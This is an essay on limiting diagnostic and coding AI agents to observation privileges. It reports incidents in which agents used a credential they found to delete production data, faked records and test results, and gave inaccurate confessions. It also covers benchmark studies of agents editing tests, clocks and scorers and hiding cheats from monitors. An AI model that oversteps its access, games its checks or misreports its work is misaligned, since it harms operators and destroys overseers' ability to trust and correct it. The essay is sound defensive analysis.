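# Separating observation privileges from intervention privileges for diagnostic AI agents

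## Observing a system, changing it, and why the difference matters

A diagnostic agent is an AI system that chooses its own queries and tool calls to find the cause or history of a problem. Today it is usually a large language model running in a loop. The model generates a request for a log file or a performance graph, ordinary software fetches it, and the model uses the result to generate its next request. Companies use such agents to find out why an online service has slowed down or failed, and security teams use them to reconstruct what an intruder did on a machine.

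An observation privilege is permission to obtain information about a system without changing it in any way that matters to the investigation. An intervention privilege is permission to change the system's state, configuration, data or records. These privileges resemble the read and write permissions long used in computer security, but they don't match them exactly, because an operation with "read" in its name can still have side effects. For an investigation, an agent is read-only if it cannot cause a relevant change, whatever its permissions are called.

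Most of the agents that researchers have described for running online services observe those services but don't change them. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 systems built on language models. Fourteen were copilots, which give advice while a human executes every action, and six were read-only investigators, which choose their own queries. Only two could change anything, both within narrow limits. The audit graded each system by what it did under evaluation, so it is weak evidence of how much authority companies now give their agents in private.

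### A slow payment service

Zhao and colleagues sketch an incident that shows why the distinction matters. A new release of a payment service contains a cache (a store of recently used data) with no size limit. As memory fills up, the program pauses more and more for garbage collection, the process of reclaiming memory, and payments slow down. When the checkout service gets no timely answer, it resends its requests. The extra traffic slows payments further, and eventually an alert fires. Restarting a pod (one running copy of the service) may reduce latency, the time a request takes, for a while, but it leaves the fault in place. Rolling back the release removes the fault.

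Now suppose that a diagnostic agent with both kinds of privilege responds to the alert. It finds high latency, many repeated requests and many open database connections. It restarts the service before reading the service's memory. Latency falls within a minute, and the agent reports that the service had run out of database connections and that the restart released them. The engineers raise the connection limit and close the incident, but the cache starts filling again.

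The mistake is easy to make because the restart emptied the cache, dropped the connections and broke the cycle of repeated requests all at once. Latency would have fallen whichever of these was to blame. Because the drop was about as likely if the cache was at fault as if the connections were, the likelihood ratio is close to one, and seeing the drop barely changes the odds between the two explanations. A copy of the program's memory would have distinguished them, since a runaway cache leaves a huge number of retained objects and a shortage of connections does not. The agent could have taken that copy at any time before the restart.

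### Three harms, and what read-only access does about them

Three things went wrong here, and they call for different remedies.

The most obvious problem is that the agent's restart destroyed evidence. Forensic investigators have had written advice on this for decades. The restart went against three recommendations that *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) makes to system administrators: to work from the most volatile evidence to the least, which puts memory and the list of running processes ahead of the disk; to collect evidence before analysing it; and not to shut a machine down until collection is complete.

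The agent also altered the quantity it was measuring. Contamination is a change by the investigator, intended or not, that alters the evidence later findings rely on. After the restart, the latency graph kept updating and every point on it was accurate, but the points now described a service with an empty cache. This can be harder to notice than destroyed evidence because readings keep arriving and look healthy. On a much smaller scale, Brezinski and Killalea warn against running common copying programs that update the access time of every file on a system. Those updates overwrite the times that could help show which files an intruder opened.

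The agent also fabricated a finding in its report. Fabrication means reporting a finding that no evidence supports, or producing evidence in order to support a finding. It does not require an intention to deceive. Nothing the agent read established that the service had run out of connections, so the finding would have been unsupported even if it had turned out to be right. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a test of agents that diagnose cloud failures, includes such cases. In one, the agent correctly named the component and the cause, a mismatch between two configuration labels, without checking that the labels differed.

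How much of this would have gone away if the agent had been unable to restart anything?

The clearest gain is that a read-only agent could not have wiped the memory. An engineer could still wipe it by restarting the service, or the platform could replace the pod automatically. A cache with no limit will also eventually exhaust the available memory and crash the program, which destroys the evidence. So a read-only agent still has to collect volatile evidence promptly.

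Most of the contamination would have gone too, though perhaps not all of it. Copying the memory of a running program usually pauses the program, which in a payment service slows more payments. Large log queries put load on the servers that hold the logs. These effects are small compared with those of a restart, and an investigator can record and allow for them.

Read-only access helps least against fabrication. It can stop an agent from manufacturing evidence by altering a log, configuration file or test result, but the agent can still report a finding that the evidence doesn't support. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this fairly cleanly in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* They gave agents 335 past failures from telecom, banking and marketplace services, along with the logs, metrics and traces recorded from those systems. Because the failures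 were over and the data was fixed, the agents could not disturb the systems they were investigating. In 71.2% of 1,675 runs across five models, the agents gave the data a meaning it did not have, and in 39.9% they mistook a symptom for the cause. The best model correctly identified the component, time and reason together in 12.5% of cases.

Kim and colleagues also tried warning one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, about the common errors. It acknowledged the warnings in its reasoning but kept making the same errors. Kim and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the design of the agent system, because five different models failed in similar ways. That inference seems shaky, since all five ran inside the same design and a weakness shared by models of that generation would explain the result about as well. The models date from 2025, and current ones probably do better, but the problem has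 not disappeared. In *CloudIR-Bench*, published in October 2026, models working from written incident reports still made up plausible causes. One blamed failed file uploads on a generic fault in a "backend service, API, or database". The real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, the component that distributes traffic among servers. The automatic scoring gave the wrong answer high marks because it shared so many words with the right one.

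A read-only agent investigating the payment service might well have blamed the database connections anyway, but an engineer who doubted the report could still have looked at the memory.

### Two older rules

In computer security, the principle of least privilege is that each party gets only the permissions its task needs. The standard statement of the principle is in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which gives two reasons for it. It limits the damage from an accident or error, and it reduces the number of programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. The second reason matters especially in an investigation. If the agent cannot restart the payment service, investigators can rule it out as the cause of an unexplained restart.

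The rule is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent receives its task in ordinary language, and the permissions it needs change with every request. Diagnosis is harder still, because an investigator does not know at the start which records will matter.

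A sensible approach is to set observation and intervention privileges separately, giving agents wide access to observe and very little to intervene. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends this, citing one practitioner's account of a year of deploying agents inside a company. Narrow permissions had left agents reasoning from incomplete information, while broad ones had let small mistakes do great damage. A single account is weak evidence, but the argument for separation does not depend on it. Wide observation also carries a risk, since an agent can disclose anything it can read. Customers' card numbers may therefore have to be withheld even from an agent that cannot change anything.

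The other rule is separation of duties. NIST's *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, describes it as the principle that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system alone. For example, the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. This is stricter than least privilege, which allows an agent that diagnoses and repairs the payment service to hold the permissions for both tasks, because its job needs them. Separation of duties would require one party to propose a restart and another to approve it. According to *AOI* (2026), a design for cloud-diagnosis agents, standard automation often combines diagnosis and repair permissions.

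### Where a limit can sit

Suppose the engineers decide that the agent must not restart anything. They can put that limit in three places.

An operator can tell a diagnostic agent in its instructions not to change anything. This is easy and often works. But Christodorescu and colleagues stress that a limit which depends on a model's training or instructions holds only with some probability, and that the probability varies with what the model is reading. If the model obeys the limit 99% of the time, an attacker can search for inputs that produce the other 1%. A diagnostic agent is particularly exposed because it reads logs and files that other people may have written, and the model can treat text in them as instructions, a problem known as prompt injection. Jarmak makes the more basic objection that a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of the agent's ability to act.

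They can instead limit the tools. The agent gets one function that fetches metrics and one that fetches logs, but none that restarts a service. This works as long as the tools are narrow. A general-purpose command line is a single tool, but an agent that can read logs with it can often restart a service too. For this reason, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) extends least privilege beyond the list of tools to the arguments of each call, the data returned, and the authority an agent passes to any sub-agent.

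The limit can also be placed in the system that would carry out the operation. The agent's credential does not include the right to restart, so the server rejects the request whatever the model has concluded. The component that allows or refuses an operation is called the enforcement point, and here it lies outside the agent. Jarmak describes a benchmark that moved a rule against editing certain files from the prompt to file ownership, after which the operating system denied the writes. The write blocker, which lets forensic examiners read a disk without altering it, works on the same principle. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) makes the strongest case for this approach, arguing that nobody can misuse a credential that was never issued, so the protection should hold up as agents become more capable.

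That is true of the missing credential, but an agent may be able to get the same result in other ways. Jarmak lists several, such as taking on an administrator's role, finding a stored password or token, or asking a helper service with wider rights to act for it. In the payment example, an agent that isn't allowed to restart the service but can edit its deployment settings could still cause a restart, because Kubernetes, the platform that many companies use to run such services, replaces running pods when certain settings change. Jarmak advises testing the limit by attempting the forbidden operation with the agent's own identity and checking that the system refuses it, and repeating the test whenever roles or tools change.

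### Four questions

Four questions bring out how any arrangement of this kind works, whether the investigator is examining a seized disk or a live service.

What counts as a change depends on the inquiry. A new access time on a file may ruin an intrusion case, and a two-second pause in a running program may ruin a latency study, but neither change matters to the other inquiry.

If the model enforces the limit, the limit is only an instruction. If a server or device enforces it, it matters who can change that component's settings, and whether the agent can.

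*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging every tool call with its arguments and result, based on experience with agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility near Chicago. Such a log is useful as evidence only if the agent cannot rewrite it. It also supplies provenance, the link between a finding and the source, time and operation that produced it. In the payment case, a log showing a restart with no memory read before it would have been enough to cast doubt on the report. The agent's own account cannot replace the log. Jarmak describes an agent that took over a nearly finished checklist from an earlier attempt, which had in fact changed nothing. The new agent ticked off the remaining items and declared the task complete, also without changing anything.

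When customers are waiting to pay, somebody may have to restart the service before the diagnosis is finished. In the procedure Jarmak proposes for a failed software release, the agent can read everything relevant but must ask permission to roll back the release, naming the service, the version to restore and the expected effect. A person or a separate policy check approves that one operation, and the permission expires once it is done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for explicit authorisation whenever an agent's access widens. Approval takes time, and Jarmak warns that reviewers who face many near-identical requests start approving them by reflex.

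Sometimes diagnosis requires a change, because two possible causes leave the same traces and only an experiment can distinguish them. More often, as with the payment service, the conflict is over timing, and the engineers can work around it by taking one slow pod out of traffic, keeping it running so that the agent can read its memory, and restarting the others.

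## The PocketOS deletion and the Replit false reports

The agent in the payment example started with permission to restart the service. At PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses, a coding agent gained the power to delete the production database when it read a file partway through a task.

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool from Anysphere, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The most detailed account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS founder Jer Crane posted on X in April 2026. Crane was angry and had contacted lawyers, so his account needs checking, but it holds up on the central events. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the version of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data, and reproduces the same command.

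### Nine seconds

The agent was working in staging, a copy of the software where developers test changes before customers see them. It encountered a credential mismatch, meaning that a key or password was not the one the system required. It then searched for an API token, a string that a program sends with a request to prove it is authorized. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.

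The agent attached the token to a single request to delete a storage volume. The volume held the production database, which customers were using. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume at once. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups attached to the volume.

The agent acted as though deleting the volume would fix the mismatch and only staging used it, which amounts to a small diagnosis. Neither Crane nor Railway describes any evidence the agent had for either belief. Looking up which environment used the volume would have shown that production depended on it, without changing anything.

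### The date, the outage and the data

Crane posted on Saturday 25 April that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon, which was Friday 24 April. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* give the same date. In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, a report for ABC News, Leib (2026) calls Sunday the day after the incident, but seems to be counting from Crane's post.

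The length of the outage is less clear. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written database entry, reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, and doesn't mention any recovery. In Crane's post, however, 30 hours is the time between the deletion and when he wrote the post. By then he had restored a three-month-old backup and his customers were working again, but without any bookings made after that backup. On Saturday morning people had arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He doesn't say when the software itself was working again.

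PocketOS got its missing data back on Sunday, according to Leib. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* shows Crane's announcement dated Monday, which may only be due to a time zone difference. PocketOS was therefore without its recent data for roughly two days. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes, but he was counting from when he and Crane got in touch.

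Abdelwahab says that PocketOS got all its data back. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site even for customers who haven't set up any backups, so the widely repeated claim that the agent destroyed every backup is wrong. Crane had good reason to believe it that weekend, because the deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

He was also lucky in how the agent deleted the data. Another Railway customer, who had accidentally wiped tables from inside a production database, asked for the same recovery in a forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The customer was told that the cases were very different, because deleting a volume happens in Railway's infrastructure and Railway had a snapshot to cover it. If the agent had emptied PocketOS's database from the inside, the company might have been left with only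 its three-month-old copy.

### How reading became acting

Some critics said that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," Information Age reported. He had not intended to give the agent access, but the token was a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. Once the agent had read the token and could send a request over the internet, it could do everything the token allowed.

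Permission to read a usable credential should therefore count as an intervention privilege, even though opening the file changes nothing. Making PocketOS's files read-only would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent could still have read the token and the deletion took place on Railway's servers.

Diagnostic agents are especially exposed to this problem because they need to read configuration files, environment variables and logs, where developers often leave keys and passwords. An agent investigating a credential mismatch also has a legitimate reason to look at credentials. One safeguard is to give the agent a tool that reports whether two keys match without revealing either. Another is to block network requests from the agent's machine to anything outside the investigation.

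Blunter restrictions can hinder diagnosis. Railway lets administrators mark an environment as restricted, which hides its variables from other members. According to Abdelwahab, it also hides the logs, metrics and configuration, which are most of what an investigator needs. He recommends connecting agents through a Railway service that offers a fixed set of tools, issues short-lived tokens and leaves none on disk. He says this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but an agent with a command line can still ignore the approved tools and use an old token that someone left in a file, much as the PocketOS agent did.

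Human intruders use the same route. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Railway that October in which an intruder moved between systems and decrypted customer variables from up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Developers commonly keep passwords and keys in such variables. The recovery included rotating credentials, which means replacing them so that stolen copies stop working. Rotation would also be sensible after an agent has read live keys it did not need.

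### Instructions and enforced limits

Both Cursor's built-in rules and the company's own project rules applied to the PocketOS agent. One rule, as the agent later quoted it, prohibited destructive commands in git, which tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, the rule didn't cover deleting storage at Railway. Better wording might have helped, but only if the model followed the rule. Crane also quotes Cursor's documentation on guardrails that can stop commands harmful to production, but doesn't establish why they didn't stop this one.

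Railway's server did enforce a limit, since it would have refused a request without a valid token. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a more restricted token. Crane says that Railway offered no way to restrict tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a project, and says that a project token can cover a single environment. He says that Crane's token covered the whole account, but concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

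They may both be partly right. A token confined to staging could not have touched production. But this token was for managing domains, presumably including the live ones, and Abdelwahab distinguishes account, workspace and project tokens by where they work, not by which operations they allow. He describes only OAuth, a login method Railway designed for outside apps acting on a user's behalf, as having granular permissions. He doesn't say whether those permissions could let an app change a domain but not delete a volume.

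Railway's dashboard, which people normally use to delete things, also had a 48-hour undo period. The API, which the agent used, had no undo period until Railway added one afterwards. The data survived because the request did not destroy the copy at another site.

Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. His first suggestion, typing the volume's name, does not meet this requirement, because an agent can type a name. A message to somebody's phone would meet it if the agent cannot read messages on that phone.

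### Replit and the invented records

Nine months earlier, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, his community for software founders, by describing what he wanted to an AI agent from Replit. According to SaaStr, after nine days the agent deleted a production database with records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin posted about it on 18 July 2025.

He had declared a "code and action freeze" beforehand. Fortune (2025) describes the freeze as a measure to prevent changes to production, but it seems to have been only an instruction. In response, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a planning mode that could not endanger live code and introduced automatic separation between development and production databases. The planning mode would have been largely unnecessary if the freeze had been enforced.

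California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes posts in which Lemkin says the agent also hid the deletion and falsely claimed that unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) had passed. He found out when a batch job failed and he pressed the agent for an explanation.

The agent seems to have started faking data before it deleted the database. TechSpot places the fake data, fake reports and false test results before the deletion. Gizmodo reports that the agent was faking output by the fourth day, when it was also overwriting parts of the app to fix bugs, and TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates that day to 13 July. In the popular version, which SFist (2025) roughly follows, the agent invented people after the deletion to cover up the missing database. The earlier timing is more convincing because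 it follows Lemkin's posts as he wrote them. He later put the number of invented people at 4,000, according to Audience Intelligence's *Twelve days into the experiment*, a weaker source than the others.

The earlier timing also makes the invented records more relevant to diagnosis. An app full of plausible user records looks as if it works, so the fake data made the bugs harder to see. Here the agent fabricated evidence, whereas in its claim about the tests it reported a finding with no evidence behind it.

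The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried it anyway and got his data back. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, quoting the magazine Fast Company, credits Replit with the recovery, but the accounts agree that the data was recoverable.

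### What a confession is worth

When their users demanded explanations, both agents produced confessions that newspapers quoted widely. Replit's agent wrote, "I destroyed months of work in seconds," but the app was nine days old and the data had survived. A confession can be as inaccurate as a denial, and readers are less likely to check it because it seems to go against the speaker's interest.

The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had checked nothing and had violated every principle it was given. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* concluded that the AI had knowingly broken its guidelines. The agent's statement doesn't establish that, because the model generated it after the damage was known, in reply to a demand for an explanation. The model could draw on whatever remained of the conversation, but it had no separate record of what had led it to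 generate the command. Live Science adds that AI agents can be sycophantic, producing whatever will appease the user.

An accusing question invites an apology, and the model might well have given much the same one whether it had wrongly assumed that the volume belonged to staging, misread an identifier, or never represented the difference between staging and production. Like the fall in latency after the restart, the apology does little to favour one explanation, because it would probably appear under all of them.

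Parts of a confession can still be checked. A log of tool calls would show which files the agent opened, whether it read Railway's documentation and what request it sent, but not why it did these things. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, notes that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's diagnosis of itself and so isn't wholly reliable. Railway could independently confirm the request. But when Abdelwahab writes that the agent judged deletion a reasonable step, he is presumably relying on the same confession, so his statement adds no independent support.

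Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is somewhat better evidence, because knowledge of the outcome cannot have shaped it, but it is still far from conclusive. In the cloud-failure experiments by Kim and colleagues, a model acknowledged warnings in its reasoning and then made the errors anyway.

### Could a person have done the same?

One could argue that these were ordinary failures of access control. Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blames the decision to give an agent access to production. According to PC Gamer, Crane conceded to a critic that PocketOS had made a mistake by keeping a production key on a company computer. Cloud customers can also lose everything without an AI agent. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how a fund managing $124 billion survived such a deletion only because it had a backup with another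 company.

This reply is mostly right about the deletions. A narrower token, a delay on deletion or a separate production database would have limited the damage whatever was happening inside the model, and none of these safeguards is new.

It is less convincing about likelihood. A developer could have used the domain token to delete a production volume, but one stuck on a staging login would be unlikely to search unrelated files for a key and try it on the company's storage. Many permission systems implicitly depend on that restraint. Abdelwahab similarly argues that agents drift from the task and tend to keep going after a mistake when a person would ask for help, although Railway has an interest in shifting attention from its own API to the agent. News reports cannot establish how often agents do this compared with engineers, because they cover spectacular cases and leave out uneventful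 work.

Such accidents have continued with newer models. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from July, says that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database that backups only partly restored. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026), published in September, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised.

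The access-control reply applies much less to Replit's false reports. Better permissions would have saved the executives' records, but the agent needed no special permission to write that the tests had passed. Lemkin needed the results directly from the software that ran the tests to catch that false report.

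## Coding agents that alter the tests they are judged by

Even results taken directly from the testing software are reliable only while the tests check what they were written to check. A coding agent can usually edit both the program it is working on and the tests, which are kept in the same project. If it rewrites a test so that faulty code passes, the software will accurately report a pass even though the code is still faulty.

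A unit test is a measuring instrument, like a latency graph, because it compares a program's output with an expected value. An agent that can edit the test therefore has an intervention privilege over the instrument. Coding is useful for studying how agents use this privilege because researchers can build tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating.

### Tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) built such tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from large open-source projects. A language model altered the tests in one of two ways. The "one-off" version changes one expected value, so that a function whose description implies the answer 2 has to return 3. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it, so the same call has to return two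 different answers.

Each altered SWE-bench test was run on the original human repair and on the unrepaired code, and the task was discarded if either passed. That left 349 tasks in each version. An agent would score zero if it obeyed its instructions, which were to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks, o3 passed 49%, and the eight models averaged 38%. Cheating was much rarer on the short problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

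Zhong and colleagues count every pass as a cheat, which is hard to dispute for the conflicting tasks. The one-off tasks are slightly less clear, since a programmer who finds a precise test beside a vague description might reasonably trust the test. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make a database tool stop using outdated setting names, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. The agent satisfied the test and described the change as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues can't tell whether it had misunderstood the task or was making an excuse. Either way, anyone relying on the passing test would have believed that the bug was gone.

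### Writable, read-only and hidden tests

The most direct way to cheat was to edit the test. Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed one test to require the opposite result and added a comment explaining why the new version was correct. Other agents left the test unchanged and wrote code that detected it and returned the expected answer, or that counted its own calls and returned a different answer on the second. GPT-5 once created a type of error code that counted as equal to any text, which let it pass two contradictory tests.

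On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, editing tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 used all four cheating methods, each more than 14% of the time.

Zhong and colleagues varied the agents' access to the tests. In the read-only condition, they restored any modified tests before scoring, so editing them gained the agent nothing. This worked particularly well on Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests. It did nothing to stop agents from writing code only to satisfy the tests, which requires only reading them.

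Hiding the tests brought the cheating rate close to zero. Most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from agents writing code flexible enough to handle unexpected cases, which isn't really cheating. But agents also did worse on the ordinary, solvable tasks, where reading the tests helps. Zhong and colleagues recommend hiding tests where that is practical and making them read-only otherwise.

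The payment example would have the same gap. Suppose an agent must reduce latency but cannot alter the latency graph. It could make the service reject slow payments immediately. The graph would accurately show lower latency while customers failed to pay. The engineers can't hide the graph, because the agent needs it for the diagnosis, but they could judge the repair by something the agent has not seen and cannot change, such as a separate count of completed payments.

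### A way to give up

The prompt's wording greatly affected cheating on the short problems. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting problems under a loose prompt that still prohibited editing the tests, but on only 1% under a strict prompt that told it to stop if it found a flawed test. But o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strict prompt, and on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks the strict prompt only reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

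The strict prompt told agents to stop, but they kept receiving failure messages and requests for another attempt. Zhong and colleagues got better results there when they let agents end the run by submitting a phrase that called for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Diagnostic agents probably need a similar option. If an agent can only close an investigation by naming a cause, it is under pressure to name a plausible one even when it hasn't found the cause.

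### METR and the altered clock

In June 2025 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that recent models were cheating on its research-engineering tasks. Zhong and colleagues recount that the models had even replaced the function the scoring software used to tell the time, which can make a slow program appear fast.

In METR's tests, the task that models gamed most asks an agent to speed up a script that trains a model, while keeping the model's final weights (its learned numbers) nearly the same. The obvious shortcut is to skip the training and copy the reference weights supplied for comparison. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, an independent replication, ran o3 on this task ten times, and an AI judge marked all ten attempts as cheating.

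Unlike altering the clock, copying the reference weights leaves the scoring software working correctly. The script is fast and its weights do match, so making that software read-only would not prevent the cheat. Taking away the agent's access to the reference weights would at least remove the easiest route, so this cheat too depends on what the agent can read.

Telling o3 that it couldn't just copy the reference model made no difference, but adding a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the cheating from ten runs in ten to three. The experiment was small and its judge was only lightly tested, though a drop that large is unlikely to be chance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) gives figures, apparently METR's own, that point the other way. The cheating rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt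 asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended. An operator can't safely assume that an instruction that worked on one model and task will work on another.

### The tests of 2026

Newer models still cheat, though how often varies greatly. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and counted as cheating any action that went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most did not admit it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that common tactics included searching online for solutions and attacking systems outside the target. Models also probed the evaluation software to extract answers. Most of these violations involved looking or acting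 where the rules forbid it, and only some could change a measurement.

AISI used a language model to find the cheating and describes its rates as lower bounds, since the monitor may miss cases. Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where an agent can hide a cheat in a large change and explain it convincingly. The "backward compatibility" excuse was one of the explanations that got a cheat past a monitor. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on such a monitor by planting shortcuts whose use software can detect.

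The broadest current comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives each agent ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other end, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

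The overall cheating rates of 0.8% and 62.8% are upper limits on how often these agents tampered with a scorer in Gray Swan's scenarios. As Faisal describes the test, it also counts reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent assigned to free up storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it. This was destructive, but the measurement of free space was still correct.

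User complaints suggest that tampering makes up a small share of agent misbehaviour in everyday use. An AI classifier labelled 45 of 3,607 incidents in Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* as test tampering, 87 as faking a metric and 622 as destructive actions. Nobody has verified these reports, and the comparison is probably biased because users notice a missing folder much sooner than a weakened test.

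Zhong and colleagues concluded in 2025 that stronger models generally cheat more, although in their own results the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The 2026 evidence is also mixed. According to Forkast, METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated before, while the seven models with the lowest rates in Gray Swan's test were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. These tests measure different things, so they can't show that OpenAI solved the problem in between. The results are consistent with AISI's view, quoted by The Decoder, that the details of a model's training substantially affect how much it cheats.

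### How training can reward tampering

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. If an action can change the score itself, training may reinforce that action.

Let π(a) be the probability that the model chooses action a, A(a) the approval that a well-informed supervisor would give that action, and C(a) the amount that the action adds to the recorded score by corrupting it. Policy-gradient training, a standard method, changes the model's parameters on average in this direction:

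E[(A(a) + C(a)) ∇ log π(a)]

E is the average over the model's choices, and the score function, ∇ log π(a), is the direction that makes action a more likely. Training uses only the sum A + C. Suppose an honest repair earns an approval of 1, while tampering earns 0 but adds 10 to the record. The sums are then 1 and 10, so training makes tampering more likely.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a neat way around this. The model draws two actions, a and q, independently from the same probabilities. It carries out a, but asks the supervisor about q, and training uses the answer to adjust only the probability of q. If a tampers with the feedback, the recorded answer is A(q) + C(a), and the average update becomes:

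E[(A(q) + C(a)) ∇ log π(q)] = E[A(q) ∇ log π(q)] + E[C(a)] × E[∇ log π(q)]

The corruption term splits into a product because a and q are independent, and the second factor of that product is zero:

E[∇ log π(q)] = Σ π(q) × ∇π(q)/π(q) = ∇ Σ π(q) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so making some actions more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. On average, the corruption therefore cancels out, leaving the update that honest approval would have produced. In the example, if the model tampers half the time, corruption adds an average of 5 to every answer's score. The repair then scores 6 and tampering scores 5, which preserves the repair's lead of 1. Individual updates can still be far off.

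Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored its feedback, and the agent could push the blocks. An agent with standard training tampered in 78% of episodes and collected almost no apples. Training on approval for the action it had just taken, without regard to later rewards, cut tampering to 18%. Asking for approval of an action chosen independently of the one it took cut tampering to 6%, the same rate as for an agent trained on feedback it couldn't touch. Most of the reduction therefore came from the switch to approval of single actions.

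They also tried using a trained detector to penalise tampering. The detector worked well on an agent that had not trained against it, but an agent that had trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time. That agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without triggering the detector.

### Where the proof stops

The proof assumes that the corruption adds the same amount to the score whatever q is. Uesato and colleagues concede that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It does not hold for an edited test. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a test, wrong code began to pass and correct code began to fail, so the effect on the score depended on the code being scored.

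Suppose the supervisor runs the tests on proposed code and scores a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, but the executed action reverses the test results a fraction p of the time. Correct code then scores 1 − p on average and wrong code scores p. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2p and disappears once the agent tampers half the time. So decoupling could still help if tampering is rare when training starts, but it could not correct a model that already tampers habitually. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspected that their method could tolerate actions that inflate their own scores, provided the model rarely chose them.

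The supervisor's approval also has to be accurate and account for an action's later consequences. In the apple experiment, the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, which nobody has for a real software project. Judging an action the agent did not take is even harder, because the supervisor has to imagine what would have happened.

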